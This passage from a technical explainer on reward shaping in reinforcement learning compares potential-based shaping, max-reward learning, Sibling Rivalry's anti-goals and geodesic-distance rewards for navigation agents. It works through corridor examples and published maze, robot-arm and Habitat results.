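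Wiewiora's proof applies to values stored in tables, and he left continuous state spaces open. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive a counterpart for PPO, which uses a second network, the *critic*, to estimate values. If the critic has learned V − Φ exactly, the shaping rewards cancel out of the advantage estimates, and the policy receives the same updates as it would without shaping. Shaping therefore helps or harms mainly while the critic is still inaccurate. The cancellation is only approximate if the software rescales rewards during training, as theirs did.

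### Side effects within a single step

Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that the small bonus for standing still, (1 − γ)d, can total 3.24 without discounting over a 324-step episode spent at the starting distance, where that distance is set to 1. In a successful 20-step episode, it totals about 0.1. With discounting, the bonus leaves the ranking of policies the same, but it still changes the size of the rewards from which PPO learns.

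A small move away from the goal can receive a positive reward. At γ = 0.99, a robot 6 metres from its goal that moves 5 centimetres further away receives 6 − 0.99 × 6.05 ≈ +0.01. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that with every continuous potential, the reward has the wrong sign for some small changes.

Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state removes the bonus for standing still. It lowers the reward of each ordinary step by c(1 − γ) and that of the final step by c. Khabibullaev and Dandekar work through c = 1 with the path length as the distance, again scaled to 1 at the start. Standing still then costs a little wherever the agent is closer to the goal than at the start. The price is that the last step into the goal now carries a shaping penalty of almost 1, which weakens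 the signal for success. (In their experiment, this shift did not stop agents from getting stuck in loops.)

Müller and Kudenko derive which constant to add to the potential. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only when its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. They therefore add b/(γ − 1) to the potential, which adds b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to each step's reward, where r is the ordinary reward per step.

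The starting Q-values mattered even with a perfect potential. On a 25 × 25 grid with Φ = V*, agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but were slow to settle, which a starting value of 0.01 fixed. In other grid tests, with a potential based on the distance to the goal and a reward only on arrival, agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the formula.

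When each step instead gave a reward of −1, runs with the matching shift either learned very quickly or never learned. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the formula adds 20 to the reward of the last step, wherever the episode ends. Some agents therefore kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends protects the best policy, but here it also created a new place to get stuck. These grids had no walls, so a misleading distance did not cause the failure.

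The same rule can reward a fatal step. Suppose a pit lies just to the right of (6, 0) in the corridor. With γ = 1, falling in gives a shaping reward of 6.32, because the potential jumps from −6.32 to 0, while stepping up into the opening gives 0.24. Falling in and reaching the goal both bring the shaping total to 2, so the reward for arrival still makes the goal the better choice. But an agent that has never reached the goal can't learn this from its rewards. For their lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns about 0.5 and the best step forward about 0.12. They predicted more deaths early in training and observed this in their experiment.

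If the bonus rewards only approach, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), the agent earns half the sum of the absolute changes in potential on each loop, because the rises equal the falls. Going back and forth between two neighbouring MiniGrid cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118. Repeated forever at γ = 0.99, this gives a discounted return of 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0, more than the task reward for reaching the goal. With potential-based shaping, one such loop earns at most about 0.06, and the theorem guarantees that repeating it never earns more than a policy that is better under the task reward.

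### Max-reward learning

Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, change the way the agent adds up its rewards. Their agent maximises the best single reward of a run, with later rewards discounted:

Ĝ = max(r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …)

Suppose the agent in the corridor receives e⁻ᵈ after every move, which is 0.135 at the start and 1 at the goal, and the episode ends on arrival or after 14 moves. Without discounting, walking to the goal earns 1.79 and waiting earns 1.89, so an agent that maximises the sum should wait. Under the max-reward return, waiting is worth 0.135 and arriving is worth 1, so the designer no longer has to check whether many small rewards outweigh the large one. With discounting, however, the reward for arrival shrinks to γ¹³, and waiting is again worth more if γ is below about 0.86.

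Earlier work by Gottipati and colleagues learned to maximize the largest reward in an episode by replacing the sum in the Q-learning update with a maximum. This can fail when outcomes are random, because the maximum of an average can be lower than the average of the maximum. Veviurko and colleagues give an example in which the agent first receives 6 and then chooses between two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first gives 12 or 0, and the second gives 9 or 7. Counting the 6 already received, the largest reward averages 9 with the first gamble and 8 with the second, so the first is better. But the simple update averages each gamble before comparing it with the 6. It values the first at 6 and the second at 8, so the agent chooses the second.

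Their solution is to give the agent an additional input y, the best reward so far. The value function becomes the expected maximum of y and everything still to come, and obeys

v(s, y) = γ E[max(y′, v(s′, y′))], with y′ = max(r, y)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps an old reward comparable with later, more heavily discounted ones. At the start y = 0, and rewards must not be negative. Veviurko and colleagues proved that each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge even when outcomes are random. They also proved that policy-gradient methods remain valid, so they could adapt PPO as well as TD3, which learns Q-values for continuous actions such as motor forces.

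Because the policy takes y as an input, an agent can leave a local optimum without losing the reward it earned there. In the corridor, the agent keeps the 0.135 it gets from one push against the wall, even after walking away. But no square on the route gives a higher reward until (1, 2), 13 moves from the start. Max-reward learning turns the trap into a stretch of flat reward, where the agent still has to find the opening by exploring.

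### Maze and robot-arm results

Veviurko and colleagues tested this in two simulated mazes, one with a fixed goal and one with two possible goals. In both, the agent accelerates a ball towards a goal over episodes of 1,000 steps. They compared standard and max-reward versions of PPO and TD3 under six rewards: a sparse reward, the exponential of minus the straight-line distance, and four rewards based on the shortest path. For these four, they divided the maze into cells and rewarded every cell, or only every second, third or fourth cell, according to its path length to the goal.

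Agents trained on the sparse reward performed inconsistently. The straight-line reward had local optima, especially in the single-goal maze, and its results depended heavily on the maze's layout. The shortest-path rewards worked better overall. With those rewards, the max-reward algorithms succeeded at all four spacings, while the standard algorithms tended to settle on poor policies when the rewarded cells were further apart. The paper plots success rates over training but doesn't tabulate them.

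These results give the first view only partial support. Max-reward learning made the agents less sensitive to gaps between rewards, but the claim that it worked throughout is about the shortest-path rewards, which require a map. The discount factors also differed. Max-reward PPO used 0.999 and standard PPO used 0.99, so the max-reward version's horizon was on the order of 1,000 steps instead of 100. Max-reward TD3 used 0.995 and standard TD3 used 0.99. These longer horizons may explain some of the advantage, although Veviurko and colleagues tuned the shortest-path reward on the standard algorithms, which should have favoured those algorithms.

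They also tested the extra input y in the single-goal maze, rewarding every third cell and replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. Their version of TD3 solved this maze, while the earlier max-reward method without y gave highly inconsistent results.

In the robot-arm task Fetch Push, a simulated seven-joint arm pushes a puck to a target on a table, and in Fetch Slide it has to send the puck to a target beyond its reach. The only reward, given at each of the 100 steps, was minus the straight-line distance between puck and target. Max-reward TD3 learned to reach the target in both tasks and standard TD3 failed to learn either, so in these tests changing how the agent counts its rewards was enough, without a better distance measure.

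However, neither task puts a wall between the puck and its target. Veviurko and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely the puck reaches its target during training. A standard learner builds each estimate on other estimates that are still changing, whereas a max-reward learner that receives its best reward can use that reward as a fixed value to learn from. If they are right, the method solved slow learning, and the tests don't show whether it would free an arm that had settled on the wrong side of an object.

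## Second view: reward each run for ending away from its paired run

On the second view, the designer keeps the reward based on straight-line distance to the goal and also rewards the agent for ending far from the place where it tends to get stuck. This got the agent to the goal on the circular track, but the experimenters had to know where the trap was. Trott and colleagues call such a place an *anti-goal*. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, finds anti-goals without a map by running the policy twice and using the end of each run as the anti-goal for the other.

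Training on a distance reward makes a policy more likely to end its runs close to the goal. So of two runs by the same policy, the one that ends closer shows where training is taking the policy, and early on that is often toward the trap.

### The algorithm

Each round of training repeats four steps many times:

1. Pick a start s₀ and a goal g, and run the current policy twice from s₀ towards g. The two runs are *sibling rollouts*. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, so they usually end in different places.
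2. Give each run a new reward r′, with the state in which its sibling ended as the anti-goal ḡ.
3. Check which run ended closer to the goal.
4. Keep the farther run for training. Keep the closer run only if it reached the goal or if the two runs ended within a distance ε of each other.

The new reward for a run that ends in state s is

r′ = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and otherwise min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)]

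A failed run's reward is therefore its distance from the sibling's end minus its remaining distance to the goal, capped at 0. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO then updates the policy from the kept runs. The critic also takes the anti-goal as input, since the same end state can get different rewards with different siblings. The policy takes only the state and the goal.

Suppose one run in the corridor stays at the start, (0, 0), across the wall from the goal at (0, 2). The table compares the other run's plain distance reward with its r′ for several possible endpoints.

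| Run ends at | Distance to goal | Distance to sibling's end | Plain reward | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | 2.24 | 1 | −2.24 | −1.24 |
| (3, 0) | 3.61 | 3 | −3.61 | −0.61 |
| (6, 0), below the opening | 6.32 | 6 | −6.32 | −0.32 |
| (6, 2), through the opening | 6 | 6.32 | −6 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 3.61 | −3 | 0 |
| (0, 2), the goal | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The plain reward is higher for a run that ends at (3, 0) than for one that ends at (6, 2), at −3.61 and −6 respectively. Under r′ the order reverses, with −0.61 for (3, 0) and 0 for (6, 2). Along the whole bottom row, the plain reward falls as the agent approaches the opening, while r′ rises. Under r′ the start is the worst of these places to end, so setting out is worthwhile even if the agent never arrives. Under the plain reward, it was worthwhile only if more than 40% of attempts succeeded.

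Beyond the opening, r′ stops guiding the agent for a while because it is 0 at every square closer to the goal than to the anti-goal. For example, (6, 2) and (3, 2) earn the same. If the anti-goal were fixed at (0, 0), the agent would have only the reward for arrival to guide it there. In Sibling Rivalry, the anti-goal moves with the policy. Once both runs end in the top row, for example at (6, 2) and (5, 2), they earn −6 + 1 = −5 and −5 + 1 = −4, so the run nearer the goal earns more again.

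### Why the closer run is often left out

The new reward would not get the agent out of a dead end if the algorithm always trained on both runs. The distance between the two end states is added to both rewards, so it can't change which is higher. If one run ends at (0, 0) and its sibling at (3, 0), the first earns min(0, −2 + 3) = 0 and the second −0.61. Training on both would reward the agent for staying at the start whenever the sibling run ended far away. The algorithm therefore drops the run that ended closer to the goal and compares the run to (3, 0) with other runs that had the same anti-goal and stayed near it.

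The threshold ε determines how often this happens, and the corridor shows why it is hard to set. Suppose the policy has begun to explore and the two runs end at (3, 0) and (4, 0), with rewards of −2.61 and −3.47. With ε = 1, the algorithm keeps both runs, and the higher reward for (3, 0) pulls the agent back towards the start. With ε = 0.5, it keeps only the run that went farther, to (4, 0). But in the top row, where the straight-line distance is a good guide, ε = 0.5 also discards the run to (5, 2) and keeps the one to (6, 2).

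Trott and colleagues measured this trade-off in the 10 × 10 point maze by training agents with each whole-number value of ε from 0 to 10. At low values the agents explored too much. They made slow progress towards the goal, and the sibling runs ended farther and farther apart for most of training. At middle values they solved the maze. At high values they went to the corridor at the top of the maze that also traps agents trained on the plain distance reward. The published results use ε = 5 in the point maze, 10 in the ant maze and no limit in the pixel task, so the designer has to find a suitable value for each task.

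On the circular track, Trott and colleagues set ε to 0 and trained with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO. The closer runs ended at the trap early in training and at the goal later.

### How the reward becomes sparse

Once the policy reaches the goal in nearly every run, a failed run's sibling has probably ended within δ of the goal. The failed run is then about as far from the anti-goal as from the goal, so the two distances almost cancel and r′ lies between −δ and 0. In the point maze, δ is 0.15, so successful runs earn 1 and failed runs earn close to 0, which is nearly the same as the sparse reward. The designer therefore doesn't need to phase out the added reward on a schedule.

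Trott and colleagues describe the method as preserving the optimal policies of the sparse task. This is true when some policy always reaches the goal, because that policy earns the maximum reward of 1 on every run. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the reward is a heuristic without a general guarantee, and when runs can fail by chance, a less successful policy can score higher. Suppose one policy succeeds in 60% of its runs and otherwise always ends at the same spot, 5 units from the goal. Another succeeds in 50% and otherwise ends equally often at two spots, 5 units from the goal on opposite sides. If every run counted, the first would earn −0.2 on average and the second −0.125, because the second policy's failed runs sometimes end far apart.

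The formal argument for using siblings is also incomplete. It replaces the distance reward with ψ = 2φ − 1, where φ is the probability that a run ends closer to the goal than a sibling would. A run that beats 90% of its possible siblings gets 0.8, and one that beats 10% gets −0.8. A policy-gradient step on ψ makes a run more likely to the extent that it appears more often as the closer sibling than as the farther one. Closer siblings would then be samples of the behaviour training is about to settle on.

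However, ψ rises and falls with the distance reward but isn't equal to it. Trott and colleagues present the step from ψ to the distance reward as a hypothesis. They support Sibling Rivalry with experiments, and don't prove that it leaves a trap or eventually reaches the goal.

### Results in the two mazes

The point maze consists of 1 × 1 squares joined so that exactly one path connects any two of them. The agent starts near the bottom left corner and must reach a goal near the top right. In the ant maze, the four-legged robot must walk round a U-shaped hallway to a goal at the far end. One policy chooses a subgoal every 20 steps, at most 5 units away in each direction, and a second policy moves the legs to reach it. Each 500-step episode therefore has 25 subgoals. Trott and colleagues trained the leg-moving policy the same way throughout and varied only how they trained the policy that chooses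 subgoals.

They compared Sibling Rivalry with the plain distance reward and with two ways of learning from the sparse reward, hindsight relabelling and *curiosity*. Curiosity adds a reward for reaching states that a separate network fails to predict. The table gives the number of training runs in which the agent found the goal.

| Method | Point maze | U-shaped ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, distance reward at the end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
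| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| PPO with curiosity | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5, with low success rates |

A second curiosity method, random network distillation, never found the goal in the point maze.

The first two rows are the clearest evidence, because both agents used PPO and the same straight-line distance. The same policy network could learn the task once the reward and the choice of training runs changed, so using straight-line distance doesn't by itself make the mazes unsolvable. The other two rows are harder to interpret because those agents had no distance reward, and hindsight relabelling also used a different algorithm, DDPG, which learns Q-values for continuous actions. With five runs per method, a difference between 2 and 3 successes is weak evidence that one method is better.

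At a reviewer's request, Trott and colleagues added a comparison with a simpler method to the published paper. This method divides the maze into cells and, at the end of each episode, rewards the agent for the number of cells it visited, on top of the sparse reward. It uses the agent's coordinates but not its distance to the goal. The added reward helped agents discover the goal, in slightly fewer episodes than Sibling Rivalry. But Sibling Rivalry solved both mazes more consistently, probably because an agent can visit many cells in an episode without going anywhere useful.

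Another reviewer asked whether the method does more than make the agent visit more varied states. In these mazes, variety seems to account for much of the gain, since rewarding it directly worked nearly as well. The distance to the goal seems to improve reliability more than speed.

### Pictures and buildings

In the picture-copying task, agents trained with PPO on the plain distance reward learned never to switch any pixels. Trott and colleagues got PPO to learn the task by using Sibling Rivalry, which worked best when they kept both siblings every time.

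The arithmetic of r′ suggests why. If the goal picture has 20 pixels on and the sibling has left the grid blank, a run that also leaves it blank earns −20. One wrong switch puts the run 21 pixels from the goal and 1 from its sibling, for −21 + 1 = −20, so the mistake doesn't lower the reward. One correct switch gives −19 + 1 = −18, a gain of 2. An untrained agent's first switch is wrong 88% of the time, so on average it loses about 0.76 under the plain reward and gains about 0.24 under r′. With this sibling, correct switches keep adding 2 until ten pixels are right, when r′ reaches 0. By then other runs will have switched some pixels too, which changes the anti-goal.

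Hindsight relabelling also solved this task, and did so quickly. DQN learned it gradually from the distance reward when Trott and colleagues gave that reward at every step, but never learned it when the reward came only at the end. The curiosity method failed, because seeking out unfamiliar pictures doesn't by itself teach an agent how its switches relate to the target picture.

The Minecraft task extends this to three dimensions. An agent has to reproduce a given structure in a space of 11 × 11 × 3 blocks, using its first-person view and a record of where each block is. The structures are rectangles of up to 34 blocks, one or two blocks high and made from one of three materials, with 4,806 combinations. The distance to the goal is the number of wrong blocks, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

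With distance alone as the reward, the agent stopped placing blocks within roughly 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build with high accuracy and often matched the structure exactly. Here the agent received the change in distance after each block, instead of one reward at the end, because this made training faster. Trott and colleagues ran no other methods on the task because it required so much computation, so the result shows that Sibling Rivalry can work on a large problem but not how it compares with other methods.

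### Would the two distances cancel in a corridor?

A reviewer of the paper by Trott and colleagues asked about a long straight corridor with the start at one end and the goal at the other. If two paired runs both stop partway, the reward pushes each one towards the goal and away from the other. For the run that stopped farther back, these directions are opposite, and the reviewer doubted that the agent would make any progress.

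Along a straight line, the two terms cancel for the farther run. If the runs end 10 and 8 metres from the goal, the farther one earns −10 + 2 = −8, and it would earn −8 wherever it stopped behind its sibling. For the closer run, the terms reinforce each other, so each metre toward the goal adds 2 to its reward. It earns −8 + 2 = −6, and if it had ended one metre closer to the goal, it would have earned −7 + 3 = −4. The agent can learn this only from closer runs that the algorithm keeps, but with any ε above 0 the algorithm keeps some, from pairs that end near each other.

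Trott and colleagues ran the reviewer's test in corridors from 5 to 25 units long, and the agents quickly solved all of them. In the longest corridor, they did so at every value of ε tried, including values that discarded most of the closer runs. The reviewer had also suggested testing two parallel corridors joined in a U, and expected the method to fail there if it had passed the first test only because of the plain distance. The method succeeded in the U too. The reviewer raised the paper's score from 5 to 6 but noted that it was still unclear why the method worked there.

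### Must the designer control where runs start?

Sibling rollouts need the same start and goal. In a simulator, the designer can usually reset the agent to any state, but two reviewers pointed out that many environments don't allow this. For example, DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments, builds a new map for every episode. A physical robot would have to return to its starting position before the second run of each pair.

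Trott and colleagues therefore repeated two experiments with paired runs that started in different places. In the pixel task, where the starting square could be anywhere on the grid, the agents learned roughly as well as before. In the point maze they learned faster, but all the starts lay in the same corner, so every run still faced the same dead ends. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that in a building where different starts lead to different traps, knowing where one run ended would be little help in predicting where its paired run is likely to get stuck. They didn't test paired runs on different maps.

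### How misleading may the distance be?

Another reviewer asked how misleading the distance could be before the method stopped working. Tests in U-shaped hallways give a partial answer, because longer sides make the distance more misleading. In the longest hallway, the trap is about 1.5 units from the goal on average, but to reach the goal the agent first has to move roughly ten times that distance away. Hindsight relabelling and curiosity both failed there. Sibling Rivalry reached good success rates, but only with ε between 0.2 and 0.8.

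That is a narrow range for a hallway about 31 units long, and well below the values of 5 and 10 that worked in the other mazes. The corridor example suggests that the algorithm can keep fewer closer runs when the detour is longer, because each one pulls the agent back wherever the route leads away from the goal. Trott and colleagues likewise report that the range of good values shrinks as the distance fits the maze less well.

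The method is meant to spare the designer from engineering a reward for each problem, and it does let them skip locating the trap. In hard mazes, though, they have to search for a working value of ε instead. The search requires no map, but testing each value takes a full training run, and if the agent fails at all of them, the designer can't easily tell whether the right value lies between two that were tried.

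### Independent tests and later work

Few other researchers have tested Sibling Rivalry. Nath, Ray and colleagues (2020) came closest to replicating it in *SIBRE*, where they ran the original code on the point maze with its settings unchanged to test an addition of their own. The addition replaces the reward at the end of an episode with the difference between that episode's return and a running average of earlier returns, so an agent earns a positive reward for doing better than it recently has. Over three training runs per version, Sibling Rivalry learned faster with this addition than without it.

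Nath and colleagues used the same code and maze, so their experiment supports the original result but does not extend it to other tasks or implementations. They also note that Sibling Rivalry works only with *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from runs of the current policy and then discard them. The method needs a lot of data both because of this and because the agent learns from only one of two failed runs when they end more than ε apart.

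This drawback shows in the main outside comparison, which Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) made in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent uses no distance reward. It sets itself goals in places it has reached but seldom visited, and learns from the sparse reward with hindsight relabelling. They tested it on the same two mazes and took the figures for Sibling Rivalry from its original paper.

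| Maze | Steps until Sibling Rivalry succeeds in 90% of runs | Steps needed by the method of Pitis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Point maze | about 7.5 million | almost 100 times fewer |
| U-shaped ant maze | about 25 million | roughly 10 times fewer |

Part of the gap probably comes from the learning algorithm, because DDPG stores old runs and can learn from each many times, while PPO can't. But the choice of goals mattered too. Pitis and colleagues gave the same DDPG implementation several other rules for choosing goals, and none of those agents solved the point maze within a million steps. With only three training runs per method, the exact ratios are uncertain, though a factor of 100 is unlikely to be chance. Pitis and colleagues also draw the opposite lesson from the mazes, citing the Sibling Rivalry paper as evidence that straight-line distance can mislead an agent and arguing that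 it shouldn't guide exploration at all.

As of 2026, no one appears to have published a separate implementation of Sibling Rivalry tested on new tasks, and later studies of the same problem don't always include the method. *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance* (2024) uses 2D mazes with sparse and deceptive rewards and compares five other algorithms, but not Sibling Rivalry. The point maze has remained in use. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) uses the maze from Pitis and colleagues unchanged, including the 50-step limit.

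Some related work shares part of the mechanism. Before Sibling Rivalry, Liu, Trott and colleagues used an asymmetric competition to improve hindsight relabelling in *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019), and tested it on U-shaped and S-shaped ant mazes. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) examined agents that head for whatever looks most similar to the goal in a learned representation. As these agents revisit a place without finding the goal, its representation moves away from the goal's, so they go elsewhere. The effect resembles a moving anti-goal, but it comes from the representation and needs no paired runs. If the agent never reaches the goal, every place eventually looks equally dissimilar to the goal, and the representation stops guiding the agent.

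*Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (2026) also uses a reward for distance between independent samples, though its aim is to make a video model generate different outcomes with the right frequencies, not to escape a trap. One of its derivations also applies to Sibling Rivalry. When an algorithm judges each sample in a group of G by subtracting the average reward of the others, only (G − 2)/(G − 1) of the effect of the distance between samples remains. For a pair, that is zero, because both rewards contain the same distance and the subtraction cancels it. Replacing PPO's critic with a direct comparison of the two siblings would therefore remove what the anti-goal adds, except where the cap at 0 applies.

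In *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) object to anti-goals in general, arguing that each one may create further local optima and that the agent may still never find a solution. Their criticism applies most directly to anti-goals that an expert picks by hand, and Trott and colleagues gave the same reason for not keeping an anti-goal fixed. The original experiments show no agent caught in a new trap, but the slow progress at low ε shows that pushing siblings apart can work against reaching the goal. Hlynsson and Wiskott did not compare their method with Sibling Rivalry. They propose using temporal distance, which would remove the misleading distance instead of correcting for it.

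## Third view: measure distance along the free path

In the third view, the designer rewards the agent for reducing the geodesic distance to the goal, which is the length of the shortest obstacle-free path, instead of the straight-line distance. This requires a map of the obstacles, which is easy to get in a simulator because the simulator must already store the position of every wall to keep the agent from walking through it.

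With this distance, a wall no longer creates a trap. From any position connected to the goal, the agent can follow a shortest path, and each metre along it lowers the geodesic distance by a metre. The robot whose charger lies 6 metres away behind a partition, with a free path of 10 metres, earns 1 for driving the 3 metres straight to the partition. Pushing against it then earns nothing, while each metre along the partition towards its open end earns 1. Navigation functions had a similar advantage but needed a formula for every obstacle, whereas an ordinary search algorithm can compute geodesic distance around obstacles of any shape.

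### Computing the shortest path

On a grid, the simplest method is breadth-first search, which counts moves outward from the goal. In the corridor, this gives the number of moves left, from 0 at the goal to 14 at the start. One search covers every starting square, though a new goal requires a new search.

If the designer then rewards progress, every correct step earns +1. The agent has earned 6 by the time it stands below the opening, whereas rewarding progress in straight-line distance would have given it a total of −4.32.

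Breadth-first search treats all moves as equally long. Dijkstra's algorithm can also handle moves of different lengths, such as diagonal moves of length √2, because it always continues from the square with the smallest total distance so far. Allowing diagonal moves reduces the computed distance to a goal three columns and four rows away from 7 squares to 5.24, which is closer to the true distance of 5. A*, a faster variant for a single start and goal, adds the remaining straight-line distance to each total, so that it searches towards the goal first. A* doesn't get trapped in a dead end, because it keeps a list of the other squares it has reached and goes back to them.

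Fast marching, for which the object-search paper *PONI* (2022) cites a 1999 review by Sethian, removes most of the remaining error. It treats distance as the arrival time of a wave that spreads from the goal, and finds the value T of each new square from

(T − a)² + (T − b)² = h²

Here h is the width of a square, and a and b are the values of the horizontal and vertical neighbours closest to the goal. For a square diagonally next to the goal, a = b = h = 1 and T is 1.71, compared with 2 for counting moves and 1.41 for the true distance. Smaller squares bring fast marching closer to the true distance, but counting horizontal and vertical moves overestimates a diagonal by 41% however small the squares are.

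Simulators of buildings often provide a *navigation mesh*, a set of connected polygons that cover the floor where the agent can stand. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) run A* on such a mesh to find the shortest paths in scanned homes and offices.

### Point-goal navigation

In *point-goal navigation*, an agent starts in a building it has never seen and has to reach a point given by its coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 3 metres west of the start. Under the rules in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the agent has a camera for colour, depth or both and a sensor for its own position and heading, but no map. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or declare that it is done. It succeeds if it declares that it is done within 0.2 metres of the goal and within 500 steps.

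The agent always knows its straight-line distance to the goal. *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021) notes that it must still learn to let this distance grow for a while, or it will fail at the first obstacle.

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed the usual score for this task, *success weighted by path length* (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

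N is the number of test episodes. For episode i, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the geodesic distance from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. If a robot drives 12.5 metres to the charger behind the partition and the shortest path is 10 metres, it scores 10/12.5 = 0.8. If it fails in a second episode, its SPL over the two episodes is 0.4.

An SPL of 0.5 can mean that the agent failed half the time but otherwise took the shortest route, or that it always arrived but by routes twice as long as necessary. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats these two cases from Anderson and colleagues, who considered 0.5 a good level for complex, unfamiliar buildings. Computing SPL requires the geodesic distance, so anyone who can compute SPL in the training buildings can also compute a geodesic reward there.

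*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator for such tasks. Its agent was a cylinder 0.2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high that moved without error and always knew its exact position. The simulator was fast enough to train PPO agents for 75 million steps, compared with 5 million in earlier studies, according to *Embodied AI-Driven Operation of Smart Cities* (2021). Agents with only a colour camera did no better than blind ones, and agents with only a depth sensor reached the highest SPL.

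Savva and colleagues described the difficulty of a set of episodes by its average geodesic distance and its average ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance, according to *Learning to Explore using Active Neural SLAM* (Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020). The ratio is 1.67 for the robot behind the partition and 7 for the corridor. Episodes with a ratio near 1 hardly test whether an agent can get around obstacles, so a designer can use the ratio to filter out most of them. However, the ratio is only a rough guide to traps. The straight-line distance rises by just 0.2 metres along the shortest route past the partition, but a robot that has already driven up to the middle of the partition must let it rise from 3 metres to 5.

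### DD-PPO and its reward

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) spread PPO over 64 GPUs and trained point-goal agents in Habitat for 2.5 billion steps, which took 2.75 days. At one step per second, that is about 80 years of experience. One of their agents was still improving after a billion steps.

Yokoyama and colleagues describe the reward as the agent's geodesic progress in metres at every step, minus 0.01 to discourage unnecessary actions, plus a final reward if the agent succeeds. Wijmans and colleagues multiplied the final reward by the episode's SPL, while Yokoyama and colleagues fixed it at 2.5. The table shows the rewards under the fixed version for the robot behind the partition, without discounting.

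| Run | Progress | Step penalty | Final reward | Total | Total without progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives 12.5 m and stops at the charger after 65 steps | 10 | −0.65 | 2.5 | 11.85 | 1.85 |
| Wanders for 500 steps and ends where it began | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Stops at once | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Since progress adds up to 10 on every route to the charger, only the step penalty and discounting make a short route worth more than a long one. Multiplying the final reward by SPL would also favour short routes. In the first run, this would reduce the final reward from 2.5 to 2.

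With this kind of reward, agents succeeded in over 96% of episodes and reached an SPL above 0.91, according to Yokoyama and colleagues. The winner of the first Habitat challenge in 2019, which combined learning with classical methods, reached an SPL of 0.948 with colour and depth input. In 2020 the organisers made conditions more like a real robot's, and the best entry succeeded in only 28% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.21. The earlier high scores therefore apply to agents with ideal sensors and movements. They also don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the amount of training had grown more than thirtyfold since Habitat's first experiments.

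### Image and object goals in 2025 and 2026

Image-goal navigation, where the agent is given a photograph of the goal instead of its coordinates, still uses geodesic progress as a reward. *Think before Go* combines this reward with DD-PPO and a vision-language model that suggests the next short stretch, such as walking to the end of a hallway. In 14 unseen buildings, with goals up to 10 metres away, its agent succeeded in 94.0% of episodes with an SPL of 0.712. Three 2025 methods in the same comparison succeeded in 91.0% to 92.9% of episodes, with SPLs between 0.648 and 0.678. Without further training, the agent succeeded in about 80% of episodes in two other collections of buildings, with SPLs of 0.563 and 0.493.

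In object-goal navigation, the robot must find any object of a given kind, such as a chair. Madhavan, Pal and Christensen (2022), in *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation*, report that many studies reward only success and subtract a small penalty per step, while others use the geodesic distance to the nearest suitable object. Some newer systems need neither reward because they query a pretrained language model for what to do at each step instead of training a policy by trial and error. Scoring has changed less, and *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) still uses success rate and SPL, along with the cost of calls to outside models.

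### Removing the geodesic reward

If the geodesic reward is what teaches the agent to navigate, removing it should make the agent navigate much worse. In *GRIDTOPIX*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the same point-goal agent with and without this reward for 50 million steps. They also trained agents that saw a top-down grid of the walls around them instead of camera images.

| Agent | Success with geodesic progress | Success without it | SPL with it | SPL without it |
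|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 79.0% | 0.2% | 0.547 | 0.001 |
| Top-down grid of the walls | 97.5% | 94.2% | 0.853 | 0.788 |
| Camera images, taught by the grid agent | 86.4% | 81.8% | 0.690 | 0.638 |

Without the geodesic reward, the camera agent learned to declare itself done on its first move. Jain and colleagues tried 15 configurations with different random seeds and amounts of exploration, and none produced a useful policy.

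The reward table above suggests why. Without progress, a successful run earns 1.85, a run that uses up its time earns −5, and stopping at once earns −0.01. Setting out is then worthwhile only if the agent succeeds in about 73% of its attempts. An untrained agent also rarely gets the chance to succeed. If it chooses each of its four actions equally often, it ends the episode after four steps on average. The charger is at least 40 forward moves away, and only about one episode in 100,000 lasts 40 steps. (The exact step penalty in their experiment may have differed, but any penalty per step favours stopping early.)

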